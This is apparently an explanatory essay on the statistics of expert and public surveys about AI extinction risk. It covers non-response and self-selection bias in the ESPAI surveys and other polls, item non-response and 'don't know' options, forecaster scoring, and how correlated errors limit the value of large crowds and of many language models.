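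This is good evidence that the 5% median didn't come from strongly worried people answering the survey at higher rates. It is weaker evidence about people who stayed away because they thought the subject was silly or harmful. Someone who has thought very little about AI risk can still find the subject off-putting, and a sample of less interested people who did reply would miss them too. Comparing medians could also hide a difference between the two groups, since both could have a median of 5% while the share who gave 10% or more differed by several points.

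This check would miss people like Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who was invited to take the 2023 survey, read the questions and declined. He told Scientific American that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and he objected to questions that told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built. His refusal shows that some people stay away because of their views, but not how many do.

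AI Impacts reports that about 15% of the people who looked at the 2023 questions left without answering any. In its worst case, all of them would have put the risk below 10%, and counting them would reduce the share who gave at least 10% from about 47% to 40%. The real effect was probably much smaller, because those people could see only the first three pages, and extinction first came up on the third. But Dietterich evidently knew the earlier rounds, and the 15% doesn't include anyone who recognised the survey and deleted the email unopened.

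In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain why they didn't want to take part. Only 12 of many thousands did, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. Grace suggests that opinions might account for something like 10% of non-response, though she thinks even that is unlikely, and says the effect on the results would be small. If people who declined because of their opinions made up 10% of non-respondents and none of them were concerned, while all other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the true 2024 share would be about 46% instead of 51%. This small change would bring the median below 10%.

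Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, later regretted taking part because he thought the survey encouraged baseless speculation. His answers are in the data, so his objection concerns the questions rather than who answered them. Mitchell ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually respond to strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspected that junior researchers and people keen to be heard were more likely to reply. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to estimates of extremely bad outcomes, so having too many junior researchers probably didn't matter much. Keenness to be heard could matter more, and nobody can look it up for people who didn't reply.

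Another team's survey gives some reason for doubt. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of authors at two of the same conferences, in which 524 of the 2,652 people invited took part. Its median probability for "extremely bad" long-run outcomes was 2%, compared with 5% in ESPAI in both 2016 and 2022. A trend over time wouldn't easily explain a lower figure between two identical ones. The two surveys may have attracted somewhat different people, but other differences between them could also be responsible.

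The gender gap in participation suggests roughly how large the bias might be. In 2023, men were about 1.6 times as likely as women to take part. If researchers concerned about AI were also 1.6 times as likely to take part as other researchers, the true share for 2024 would be about 40%. Opinions of AI risk could affect participation more than gender does, since they are closer to the survey's subject, but the vague invitation should have weakened their effect. A factor of three therefore seems too high. A factor between one and two seems more likely, and would put the true share between about a third and a half. This range is a judgement about plausible behaviour, since none of AI Impacts' checks measures the factor directly.

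### Samples selected by interest

Selection can be much stronger when people encounter the question because they are interested in the subject. The Harvard audience had come in March 2026 to hear Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, talk about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares ran the poll with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that about 180 people attended and 89 answered both before and after the talk. The mean of 50.5% comes from those 89 people's answers before the talk, when 57% of them put the risk at 40% or higher.

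Half the audience answered both polls, a far better response rate than ESPAI's. If we assume nothing about the other half, the share of the audience that put the risk at 40% or higher could be anywhere from 28% to 79%. Even if all 180 people had answered, the polls would not have covered people who saw the book's title and decided not to come.

The poll also included a question on whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, worded as in two earlier surveys. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 respondents agreed, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Opinions may have shifted over those years, and only four of the 89 were undergraduates. Still, this gap is better evidence of selection than the gap in risk estimates, because Kestin and Soares had changed the wording of the risk question.

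Everyone in the audience had chosen to attend the talk, but some knew the arguments well and others knew little about them. Before the talk, the two groups' estimates didn't differ significantly, so weighting the audience by familiarity with the arguments would probably not have brought its estimate much closer to the general public's.

People can also drop out between two polls. The mean rose 6.4 points to 56.9% after the talk, but 40 of the 129 people who answered the first poll didn't answer the second. If none of those 40 changed their minds, the average increase for all 129 was about 4.4 points. If some of them left because the talk had made them less worried, the increase was even smaller.

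A February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders had several stages of selection. The respondents were attending the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of people who work on risks to humanity's survival. The organisers chose whom to invite, some of those invited filled in the survey, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, the mean was 34%, and nobody gave less than 5%.

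These figures may describe the attendees reasonably well, but they are poor evidence of what AI experts in general think, because people who consider a risk negligible rarely choose a career in reducing it. The consent requirement could bias the figures in either direction, since someone with an unusually high or low estimate might prefer not to share it, even in an anonymous summary. The question also covered every cause of extinction or disempowerment, not just AI, so the 25% isn't directly comparable with ESPAI's 10%.

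Critics of the summit survey said the invitees came largely from one intellectual circle. People from other circles who worry about AI, such as campaigners for a pause in AI development, were less well represented. The survey could therefore misrepresent even the people most worried about AI, and it probably makes them look more united than they are.

Interviews with company staff have the same problem, so they can't make up for the researchers missing from ESPAI. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech press report, describes interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research with current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One interviewee put the chance of human extinction at about half and another at no less than 10%. Palisade found its subjects through its own contacts, and it acknowledges that people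 with something to say were more likely to agree and that members of safety teams are over-represented. It had released 12 of the 22 interviews it had filmed, which adds another stage of selection.

### Paying a smaller random sample more

An organiser with a fixed budget can invite fewer people and spend more on persuading each of them. AI Impacts mentions about $100,000 for payments of $50. The same amount would cover payments of $250 to 400 authors, if 800 were drawn at random and half replied. The margin of error from sampling would be about 5 points, roughly twice that of ESPAI 2024. But the possible range for the true share would be 50 points wide instead of 90, and a correlation of 0.05 between replying and giving a particular answer would cause an error of only 2.5 points.

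Nobody knows whether offering $250 would persuade half of the researchers to respond. AI Impacts once offered $100, which if anything lowered the response rate. Well-paid researchers may care more about their time than the money, and an unusually generous offer from a stranger can look like a scam.

Randomly assigning different payments would be useful even if the larger one worked only partly. Suppose 10% of researchers reply when offered $50 and 51% of those are concerned, while 30% reply when offered $250 and 45% of those are concerned. If everyone who would answer for $50 would also answer for $250, the larger payment brought in an extra 20% of researchers, of whom

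(0.30 × 45% − 0.10 × 51%) ÷ 0.20 = 42%

are concerned. The reluctant respondents are less worried than the willing ones, which suggests that those who still didn't reply may be less worried again. If the two payments produced the same share, there would be less reason to fear a large bias. Grace lists an experiment of this kind among the things AI Impacts could still do.

### Following up the people who did not reply

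A more efficient approach is to leave the original survey as it is and follow up with a small random sample of the non-respondents. The organiser could telephone them, ask a colleague to introduce the survey, or ask them just one question.

Suppose AI Impacts picked 300 non-respondents at random and got answers from 240 of them, 36% of whom were concerned. Non-respondents are 90% of the people invited, so the best estimate for the whole group would be

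0.10 × 51% + 0.90 × 36% = 37.5%

A fifth of the 300 would still not have answered. If none of the researchers they represent are concerned, the overall share who are concerned is 31%, and if all of them are, it is 49%. Sampling error would add about 5 points in each direction. Even so, 240 well-chosen answers would narrow the range from 5–95% to roughly 26–54%, which thousands more volunteers could not do.

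A follow-up with non-respondents has to reach most of the people selected. The 12 people who used AI Impacts' link in 2024 to explain why they hadn't taken part are a self-selected sample of non-respondents.

It is easier to compare early replies with those that came after several reminders. If late respondents were less concerned, that would suggest people who never replied were less concerned too. But people who never reply may differ from those who reply late, because some, like Dietterich, refuse on principle and won't be swayed by reminders.

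### Weighting and its limits

Weighting means counting some answers more than others so that the sample matches the whole group on known traits. Suppose half the invited researchers work at universities and half at companies. Of the academics, 15% reply, and 60% of those who reply are concerned, while 5% of the company researchers reply, and 30% of those are concerned. Academics then supply three-quarters of the answers, and the unweighted share of respondents who are concerned is 52.5%. Giving the two groups equal weight lowers it to 45%.

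The correction works if, in both groups, the researchers who replied think like those who didn't. Suppose instead that, within each half, concerned researchers were three times as likely to answer as the others. The true shares would then be 33% for academics and 12.5% for company researchers, or 23% overall. Weighting would have moved the estimate only from 52.5% to 45%, leaving most of the error. It would also have increased the sampling error, because the result would depend heavily on the few company researchers who replied.

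Weighting ESPAI by gender would change its results very little. If women are 10% of the people invited but reply at 66% of the average rate, they make up 6.6% of the respondents. Even if women's mean estimate were 5 percentage points lower than men's, correcting the imbalance would lower the overall mean by less than 0.2 points. Such a small adjustment shows only that gender isn't an important source of bias, though people sometimes take it as a sign that a survey is unbiased.

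An analyst would ideally weight responses by prior concern about AI, but nobody knows how common that concern is among non-respondents. Weighting is even less useful for open polls such as the one at Harvard, because it cannot recover the views of people who would never attend such a talk from the answers of those who did.

### Reporting how much bias a claim can survive

An organiser who can't remove the bias can report how large it would have to be to overturn a conclusion. The full range of 5–95% is a useful warning, but its endpoints assume that all 18,000 or so non-respondents hold the same opinion, which few people believe. The formula with k lets readers choose a more plausible assumption, and an organiser can solve it for the value of k at which a claim fails.

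| Claim about the researchers invited to ESPAI 2024 | The claim fails if concerned researchers were more likely to answer by a factor of more than |
|---|---|
| At least half put the risk at 10% or more | 1.04 |
| At least a third do | 2.1 |
| At least a quarter do | 3.1 |
| At least a tenth do | 9.4 |

The claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% risk therefore holds only if there is almost no bias in that direction. The claim that at least a tenth of them do would hold even with a far stronger bias than any of AI Impacts' checks suggest. About 760 respondents put the risk at 10% or more, which is enough to show that some people who work on AI are worried about it, whatever the other researchers think.

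## Abstention: when people skip the question

People who agree to take a survey can still leave some questions blank, which survey researchers call item non-response. A blank is an abstention only if the person chose not to answer. Leaving someone out can make a crowd's estimate of extinction risk more or less accurate, depending on why they skipped the question.

### Four reasons for a blank

A respondent with no opinion, such as a computer vision researcher who has never thought about extinction, may enter 50% to mean "no idea" if she feels obliged to give a number. If one respondent in ten does this and the other nine average 10%, the mean rises to 14%. The organiser should accept "don't know" as an answer and publish how many people chose it.

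Other people skip the question because they object to it. They usually have a view, and those who find talk of extinction absurd probably have low estimates, so leaving them out raises the aggregate. The organiser needs to ask them again in words they accept, or calculate how much their absence could change the aggregate.

A third group runs out of time. If busy people think like everyone else, the organiser can ignore their blanks and shorten the survey. AI Impacts keeps ESPAI short by showing most questions to a random 5–50% of respondents. But it points out that people who say they "don't have time" can still have an opinion that affects whether they answer, because they might have found time if they had been more worried.

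Finally, someone may have a rough estimate but think that others know more. A robotics researcher who leans towards 2% might prefer to leave the question to colleagues who have studied it. Leaving her out respects her wishes and may make the crowd's forecast more accurate.

### The swing voter's curse

The economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued for this kind of abstention in *The Swing Voter's Curse* (1996), a paper about elections. Suppose three people vote on a yes-or-no question. One knows the answer and the other two toss coins. The majority is wrong only when both coins come up wrong, so it is right three times in four. If the two coin-tossers abstain, the informed voter decides alone and the group is always right.

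The "curse" is that an uninformed vote changes the result only when it does harm. If one coin-tosser has already abstained, the other can't help by voting correctly, because the informed voter would have won anyway, but she creates a tie if she votes wrongly. The same is true if she leans towards "yes", because her "yes" matters only when the informed voter says "no", and then "yes" is wrong. Both coin-tossers have to abstain, though, because if only one does and a coin toss settles ties, the group is still right only three times in four.

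The argument assumes that the voters share an aim. Suppose a partisan who always votes "yes" replaces one of the coin-tossers. If the remaining uninformed voter abstains, the vote is tied whenever the right answer is "no". If she votes "no", she cancels out the partisan's vote and the informed voter decides. AI risk surveys may have partisans too, since respondents who want strict regulation have a motive to give high numbers and those who fear regulation have a motive to give low ones. If so, moderate answers from less informed people would be useful.

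It also assumes that abstainers know less than the others and know that they do. On AI risk, it isn't clear who knows less. The Forecasting Research Institute found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate on the XPT's resolved questions, so neither group has an obvious reason to defer to the other. Someone who has argued about extinction for ten years may be more confident than a newcomer, but they have never been able to check that confidence against an outcome.

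Estimates also differ from coin tosses because even a poor estimate usually contains some information. If people's errors are independent and average zero, adding one more person to a large crowd makes its mean more accurate as long as her typical error is less than about 1.4 times that of the others. On those assumptions, only people who are considerably less accurate than the rest should abstain.

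### Experiments in which people choose their questions

*Making a Wiser Crowd* (Bennett, Benjamin and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people can tell when to answer. Participants recruited online saw 100 two-choice trivia questions in blocks of 20. Some chose five questions to answer from each block, while others had to answer five assigned at random. In a second experiment, with new participants, one group could answer as many as they liked. The table shows how often the majority answer was right.

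| Questions | Assigned at random | Chosen by participants |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, five per block | 73% | 82.5% |
| Hard, five per block | 46% | 58.5% |
| Easy, five per block, second experiment | 78.5% | 76% |
| Easy, as many as they liked, second experiment | 78.5% | 82% |

In the first experiment, results were better when people chose which questions to answer, but in the second, this gain did not recur for people who chose five per block. These percentages are noisy because there were only 100 questions. A finer measure, the average share of people who got each question right, was higher with choice in all four comparisons, although the evidence in the third was weak.

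Letting people choose their questions also left some unanswered. In the first experiment, nobody chose seven of the easy questions, and the researchers gave the crowd half a point for each. Counting them as wrong would lower the crowd's score from 82.5% to 79%, which is still better than 73%. In a survey about AI, a question that nobody chose would have no estimate.

The benefit came from people choosing questions they were good at. On easy questions, individuals got 86% right when they chose which to answer and 67% when they didn't. On hard questions the figures were 54% and 49%, too close to show a clear difference. Bennett and colleagues warn that choice could make a crowd less accurate on questions where confident people are more often wrong. Such questions are rare in trivia, but nobody can check whether questions about extinction are among them.

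*Metacognitively Wise Crowds* (Bennett, 2020) tested more directly whether people recognise their own ignorance. Bennett mixed 94 real trivia questions with six that had no right answer, such as one about the symptoms of an invented disease. The 35 participants skipped 43% of the impossible questions and 8% of the real ones, so they had some sense of what they didn't know, but a limited one. Crowds made up only of people who had skipped all six impossible questions were more accurate than the whole group. The organiser of an AI survey could similarly include a few invented technical terms, though someone who admits to not knowing a term may still be a poor judge of extinction risk.

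Evidence from real forecasting is less encouraging. Bennett's team in a forecasting competition run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, received 600 online workers a week. For the first seven weeks, the workers could choose any open question, and 54% of their forecasts went to the most popular quarter of questions. Some questions had as few as five forecasts after a week. The team then let workers choose new questions only from the ten with the fewest forecasters.

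Before the change, the team's Brier score (on a scale from 0 to 2) was 0.040 worse than a comparison group's, and afterwards it was 0.026 better. This suggests that less choice helped, but the statistical test was inconclusive. Free choice may matter less here partly because forecasters researched a question after choosing it, so what they knew beforehand was a poorer guide to how well they would do.

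### When a blank hides a low estimate

Suppose 100 people take a survey and 60 of them answer the extinction question, with a mean of 10%. The other 40 skip it because they think the idea is silly, and each would have said 1%. The published mean is 10%, but the mean for the whole group is

0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 1% = 6.4%

The median could move further. Adding 40 answers at or near the bottom would put the median of all 100 about a sixth of the way up the original 60 answers, instead of halfway.

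The 6.4% figure correctly describes what the 100 people think. It is a better estimate of the risk only if the 40 know roughly as much as the 60. An analyst who sees only the blanks can't tell whether they come from sceptics or from people deferring to others. With no assumptions about the missing answers, the full mean could be anywhere from 6% to 46%. This range extends much further above 10% than below it because an estimate can be at most 10 points lower but up to 90 points higher.

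### Blanks in ESPAI

Respondents rarely skipped questions in the 2023 ESPAI. According to AI Impacts, an average of 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, excluding questions about demographics and those that asked for written comments. The lowest rate was 90%, for a question about how many years it would take to automate the job of AI researcher. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the last page.

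Of the 2,778 respondents, 2,637 answered one of the three wordings of the extinction question. If the other 141 had all said 0%, a mean of 16.2% would fall only to 15.4%, and if they had all said 100%, it would rise to 20.5%. For the median, AI Impacts assumes a case worse than what happened, in which the least worried 5% left before the question and the next least worried 5% skipped it. The true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is still 5%.

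The 2024 median of 10% is less secure, because only 51% of the answers to the three wordings were 10% or more, and 91 respondents gave no answer. If all 91 had answered below 10%, that share would have been 48% and the median for the combined wordings would have been below 10%. The median would also have been below 10% if about two-thirds of the 91 had answered below 10% and the rest had answered 10% or more.

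AI Impacts argues that the low drop-out rate also suggests that few researchers ignored the invitation because they expected questions about extinction. If many had, others should have left when they reached those questions, and hardly anyone did. This is reasonable evidence, but respondents had been offered $50 to finish. Someone who disliked a question could enter a number and carry on, so the low number of blanks doesn't mean that nearly everyone had an opinion.

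### Drop-out during the XPT

Far more people dropped out of the XPT, which required months of work. About 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts left before the end. Most of them had probably already entered forecasts, since the published medians for AI extinction include 29 of the 32 AI experts and 88 superforecasters. The tournament therefore lost fewer estimates than these rates suggest.

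Because some participants dropped out, there was less discussion and there were fewer revised forecasts. Participants have said that experts and superforecasters began to exchange arguments only after months of work, when effort was already fading. Experts who had left by then could neither persuade the superforecasters nor be persuaded by them. This may partly explain why the two groups' estimates stayed so far apart, but it doesn't explain why those who did join the discussion changed their minds so little.

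The experts who remained may also have been unusually interested in existential risk. Superforecasters were used to long tournaments, but most experts had to fit this one around other work, so those with a strong interest in the subject had more reason to stay. Interest was already high among the experts recruited. About 42% of them had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern that AI could cause human extinction is common in that movement.

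One participant who withdrew early found it tedious to reword the same general scepticism about extinction for question after question. The participant had lost interest when the team's discussion never got going, but also objected that the questions seemed to take a substantial risk for granted. An organiser who recorded only the withdrawal would miss this objection, which is the reason for leaving that could bias the result.

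### Does a "don't know" option help?

Survey researchers disagree about whether to offer "don't know" as an answer. Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues analysed nine experiments in three household surveys in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (2002). The least educated respondents were the most likely to choose the option, and offering it reduced the number of answers without improving the rest. The researchers concluded that it encourages satisficing, which means doing just enough to get past a question. Many survey organisations have since left the option out.

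Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, tested this again online. They asked 4,810 Americans whether they supported or opposed eight policies, and offered "don't know" to a random half. The option changed estimated public support on only some issues, generally by one to three percentage points. The effects were mainly on less prominent issues and among people who knew little about politics. People who were offered "don't know" but still gave an opinion were more confident in their opinion than people who weren't offered the option.

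They also asked some questions a second time, reversing who was offered a "don't know" option. One respondent, who had said "don't know" about the federal estate tax and then found that option missing, wrote to complain that the second answer was "forced and therefore invalid". Krosnick and colleagues had the opposite worry, that the option lets people with real opinions avoid working them out. Both problems probably occur, and Elkjær and Wlezien's results suggest that forced guesses matter most on unfamiliar subjects.

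Most of the public is less familiar with the probability of extinction from AI than with any of those policies, so there is a good case for offering "don't know" in public polls. The case is less clear for polls of AI researchers. Elkjær and Wlezien cite work by the political scientist Adam Berinsky, who found that on controversial subjects such as racial integration, the option lets people hide opinions that others would disapprove of. A researcher who thinks her colleagues would laugh at a high estimate, or be angered by a low one, could also choose "don't know" to hide her view.

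### Scoring people who answer only some questions

Forecasting platforms need a way to score people who skip questions or join late. A plain average of Brier scores, where lower is better, rewards them for avoiding hard questions. A perfectly calibrated forecaster expects a score of 0.01 on an event with a 1% chance and 0.25 on one with a 50% chance. If she answers both, she averages 0.13, but if she answers only the first, she averages 0.01 with no more skill. Adding up the scores would be worse, since someone who answered nothing would get the best total.

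Forecasting platforms compare people on the same question over the same days. Good Judgment Open takes the difference between a forecaster's score and the median score on the days when she had a forecast, then multiplies it by the share of days she covered. Metaculus's peer score also compares forecasters with one another, and it counts any time without a forecast as zero.

Suppose a question is open for 100 days, and the median daily score is 0.25 for the first 80 days and 0.05 for the last 20, once the answer is fairly clear. A forecaster who joins for only the last 20 days and scores 0.04 a day looks far better than the median forecaster, whose 100-day average is 0.21. But she beat the median by only 0.01 on the days she took part, and multiplying that by her 20% coverage gives her a credit of 0.002.

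If a scoring rule gives forecasters the same score for abstaining as for matching the crowd, those who care about their scores will answer when they expect to beat the crowd and otherwise abstain, much as less-informed voters should under the swing voter's curse. But the rule also discourages people who are slightly less accurate than the crowd, even when their errors are independent enough that including their forecasts would improve the crowd's average.

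Other ways of comparing forecasters can reward them for misreporting their beliefs. One measure in the IARPA competition divided a team's average advantage over the comparison group by how much that advantage varied between questions. In Bennett's example, a calibrated forecaster competes with someone who always says 50%. The calibrated forecaster could raise her expected result on this measure from 0.42 to 0.58 by reporting a number halfway between her real belief and 50%, even though her Brier score would get worse.

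### Designs that keep the information

An organiser can offer a "don't know" button and ask people who choose it whether they have no opinion, object to the question, lack time or prefer to leave it to people who know more. The organiser can then ask objectors a follow-up question, such as whether they think the risk is above or below 1%. In the example of 100 people, suppose only 15 of the 40 who skipped are objectors who would have said 1%, while the other 25 ran out of time and think like the 60 who answered. The mean for all 100 people is then about 8.7%, not 6.4%.

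It is often better to ask everyone who has an estimate to give it, and then ask separately how confident they are or whether they would rather leave the question to others. In the trivia experiments, everyone rated the difficulty of each question, including people who couldn't choose which ones to answer. Bennett and colleagues found that, among the people who couldn't choose, crowds of only those who had rated a question easy did better than the full crowd. With ratings like these, an analyst can calculate the result with and without the people who would have abstained, which is impossible if they leave the question blank.

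Surveys on AI risk should publish the mean both with and without the people who would rather defer to others, because confidence on this topic may reflect a firmly held theory more than knowledge. If the 40 people who skipped the question had instead answered 1% and said they would rather defer, the organiser could report a mean of 6.4% for everyone and 10% for the 60 who wanted their answers to count.

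## Small samples and shared errors

Even if an organiser invited people at random and all of them answered every question, the aggregate could still be wrong. Sampling error would still affect any claim about what the group thinks, though it shrinks as the sample grows. When someone uses the group's answers to estimate the risk itself, shared error also matters. The respondents might be mistaken in the same direction, perhaps because they have read the same books, and a larger sample would not reduce that error.

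### An interval around the median

Suppose ten randomly chosen members of a large group give these estimates:

1%, 1%, 2%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 5%, 8%, 10%, 13%

The median of the ten answers is 4%, but the median of the whole group could be different. An analyst can estimate it with the interval from the second lowest answer to the second highest, here 1% to 10%. Half the group lies below the group's median, so each randomly chosen person has an even chance of answering below it, as in a coin toss. The interval misses the group's median only if at most one of the ten answers is below that median or at most one is above it. Of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten coin tosses, 11 have at most one head and 11 have at most one tail, so the interval covers the group's median about 98% of the time.

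For larger samples, counting √n ranks in each direction from the middle and rounding outward gives roughly a 95% interval.

| Number of answers | Example | Interval for the median | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | — | Lowest to highest answer | 97% |
| 10 | The answers above | 2nd to 9th | 98% |
| 29 | XPT AI experts | 9th to 21st | 98% |
| 59 | AI safety leaders at the 2026 summit | 22nd to 38th | 96% |
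| 1,489 | ESPAI 2024, three wordings combined | 707th to 783rd | 95% |

With five answers, the range from lowest to highest contains the population median only about 94% of the time. The median can be uncertain in large samples too. In ESPAI 2024, about 730 of the 1,489 respondents gave a probability below 10%. The 95% confidence interval for the median starts at about the 707th-lowest answer, which is therefore below 10%, so sampling error alone could explain why the combined median reached 10%.

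One extreme answer moves the mean of a small group much more than the mean of a large one. If the person who said 13% had said 93%, the mean of the ten answers would have risen from 5% to 13%. The same change by one of ESPAI's 1,321 respondents in 2023 would have raised the mean by 0.06 percentage points. When a report gives only the mean of ten answers, readers can't tell whether the answers were similar or one was much higher than the rest.

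Rank intervals assume random selection, so they don't allow for self-selection, which Meng's formula addresses.

### Errors that a larger crowd cannot remove

Suppose each person's error has a part that everyone shares and a personal part that is independent of everyone else's. The correlation between two people's errors, r, is the shared part's fraction of the total variance. If σ² is the variance of one person's error, the average of n people's answers has an error variance of

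σ² × (r + (1 − r) ÷ n)

Adding people shrinks only the second term. With n independent people, the variance would be σ² ÷ n, so the crowd is worth this many independent people:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Correlation between errors | Worth of 10 people | Worth of 100 people | Limit for any crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

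If individuals are typically wrong by 10 percentage points and the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.3, the average of ten people is typically wrong by 6.1 points and the average of a thousand by 5.5. At the same correlation, the average of the XPT's 88 superforecasters is as accurate as that of 3.2 independent people, and the average of its 29 AI experts is as accurate as that of 3.1. Adding a second group with different sources of error would help far more than enlarging the first. If two large groups each had an r of 0.3 but the errors of one were unrelated to those of the other, the average of the two would be as accurate as that of 6.7 independent people.

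An analyst can't estimate r from the answers to a single question, because the spread of the answers reflects only the personal part of the error. If everyone's estimate were 5 points too high, the rank interval would shift up by 5 points but stay just as narrow. Researchers need many resolved questions to measure the correlation. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters from earlier research. The correlation could be higher for questions about AI extinction, where no outcome has yet shown any forecaster to be wrong.

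### Where shared errors come from

If a widely read argument about extinction has an unnoticed flaw, everyone it persuaded will be wrong in the same direction. A popular but mistaken reassurance would likewise give sceptics a shared error.

Social circles strengthen the effect. An AI safety leader at the 2026 summit whose colleagues mostly say 25% may hesitate to say 2%. ESPAI's respondents work at many institutions in many countries, so they probably share fewer influences, though they all see the same AI products and headlines.

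Seeing an earlier estimate can also make forecasters' errors more alike. Suppose a panel publishes a median of 10%, and in the next round each member answers halfway between that figure and their own view. If their own views average 4%, the new average will be 7%, whether the panel has 20 members or 2,000. Moving towards the published figure may be sensible for each person, since others may know something they don't, but the new average then partly repeats the old median.

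Metaculus users enter the displayed median more often than expected by chance, even after accounting for their tendency to choose multiples of five. Some of this may be careless copying. But the range containing the middle half of forecasts stayed about 21 percentage points wide as the number of forecasters grew from 4 to 32, so later users didn't noticeably cluster around earlier forecasts.

### How many forecasters are enough

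The variance formula implies that averaging n people's answers gives a fraction 1 − 1/n of the improvement an unlimited crowd would give, whatever the value of r. Ten people therefore give 90% of the possible improvement, and a hundred give 99%.

Results from Metaculus roughly fit this pattern. An analysis of yes-or-no questions with horizons under a year included 163 with between 32 and 90 forecasters. For each of these, it scored the community forecast as the number of forecasters grew.

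| Forecasters so far | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.236 |
| 4 | 0.232 |
| 8 | 0.197 |
| 16 | 0.193 |
| 32 | 0.179 |

Going from two forecasters to eight improved the score by 0.039, while going from eight to 32 improved it by only 0.018. Some of the second gain may have come from newer information, since the 32nd forecaster joined later than the eighth. Across all 626 questions in the analysis, each doubling of the crowd improved the score by 0.012, but the confidence interval included zero. The analyst, a volunteer for Rethink Priorities, concluded that he would trust a forecast from ten people about as much as one from thirty.

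He also pointed out that the people who answer unpopular questions may be the site's most active users, who tend to be good forecasters. Ten of them could therefore do better than ten casual respondents to a forum poll. Popular questions may also be easier, which would exaggerate the benefit of a large crowd.

A small crowd of good forecasters can be as accurate as a much larger one if its members' errors aren't too similar. For example, if the errors of 100 ordinary forecasters have a correlation (r) of 0.3, five people with the same r and individual squared errors 30% smaller would have an equally accurate average. But if the five belonged to one circle and their r was 0.5, the squared error of their average would be 37% larger than that of the 100.

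Choosing forecasts by how well people explain them seems to do little to improve aggregate accuracy, according to *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), which used data from forecasting tournaments. Scores for individual explanations were better at spotting poor forecasts than excellent ones, so using them removed some weak answers but barely distinguished among the rest.

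These results concern the accuracy of forecasts. An organiser who wants to know what AI researchers think still needs a large random sample, because ten answers give only a rough estimate of the group's median.

### A poll of ten to twelve METR staff

METR is a research organisation that measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Nikola Jurkovic ran an informal poll about AI timelines as an intern there, and acknowledged that the method "wasn't super robust". In a later poll, he asked METR staff how long the horizon would be by the end of 2026. Twelve people gave an average probability of 68% that it would pass 16 hours, and ten gave an average of 29% that it would pass 32 hours. Interpolating between these averages suggests an even chance that it would pass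 about 22 hours.

Only the averages are public, so readers can't calculate a rank interval or check for an extreme answer. If one of the ten had said 90% instead of 20%, the average would have been 36% instead of 29%. If the ten answers had a standard deviation of 20 points, the usual 95% interval for the average would run from about 15% to 43%. Jurkovic thought the sample was close to representative, with perhaps slightly shorter timelines than the rest of the staff.

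As a forecast, the poll is also prone to shared error. METR's staff study the same measurements and trend, so if the trend changes, most of them will be wrong together. In *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, a METR employee writes that software forecasts made only a month earlier already felt "much too conservative". The trend from 2019 to 2025 had implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. If the correlation between their errors is 0.3, the ten respondents are equivalent to 2.7 independent forecasters, and the correlation may well be higher among people who share an employer and a data set.

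The forecasts were also conditional on METR still reporting a comparable figure, which respondents thought only about 60% likely. METR had too few tasks longer than eight hours, so it might stop reporting one because horizons had become too long to measure. The conditional forecast could therefore be lower than the chance that AI passes 32 hours.

### Why 241 models are not 241 judges

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, the 241 models' estimates averaged 10.2%, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points, compared with 23 points among the 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question. If the models were independent judges drawn at random, the 95% interval for their mean would be only 9.6% to 10.8%.

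That interval describes how such models answer, not how large the risk is. Many of the models were versions of one another, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Julian Kauk, who ran the study, thinks the models' answers probably reflect published expert polls. If so, adding them to the answers of ESPAI's respondents would count some researchers' opinions twice.

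Suppose the models' shared error is typically 10 percentage points. Given their small spread of 4.6 points, r would be 10² ÷ (10² + 4.6²), or 0.83, and the 241 models would be as informative as 1.2 independent ones. Consulting all of them instead of one would reduce the typical error from 11 points to 10.

Kauk asked each model the question five times at every setting. Averaging the five answers raised their reliability from 0.54 to 0.85, where 1 means perfectly repeatable. This reduces random variation in a model's answers but doesn't correct errors the model makes consistently.

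The typical estimate rose from 7.0% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. This doesn't fit the idea that all the models simply repeat the same figure. Newer models also agreed more closely, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points, compared with 5.5 for older ones. Kauk suggests that newer models might have more information about their own abilities or might just share more training data, but his study can't distinguish between these explanations.

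Resolved questions give more direct evidence of shared error. Spiro compared three models from different companies on 568 Metaculus questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. At that correlation, any number of models combined is equivalent to at most 1.3 independent ones.

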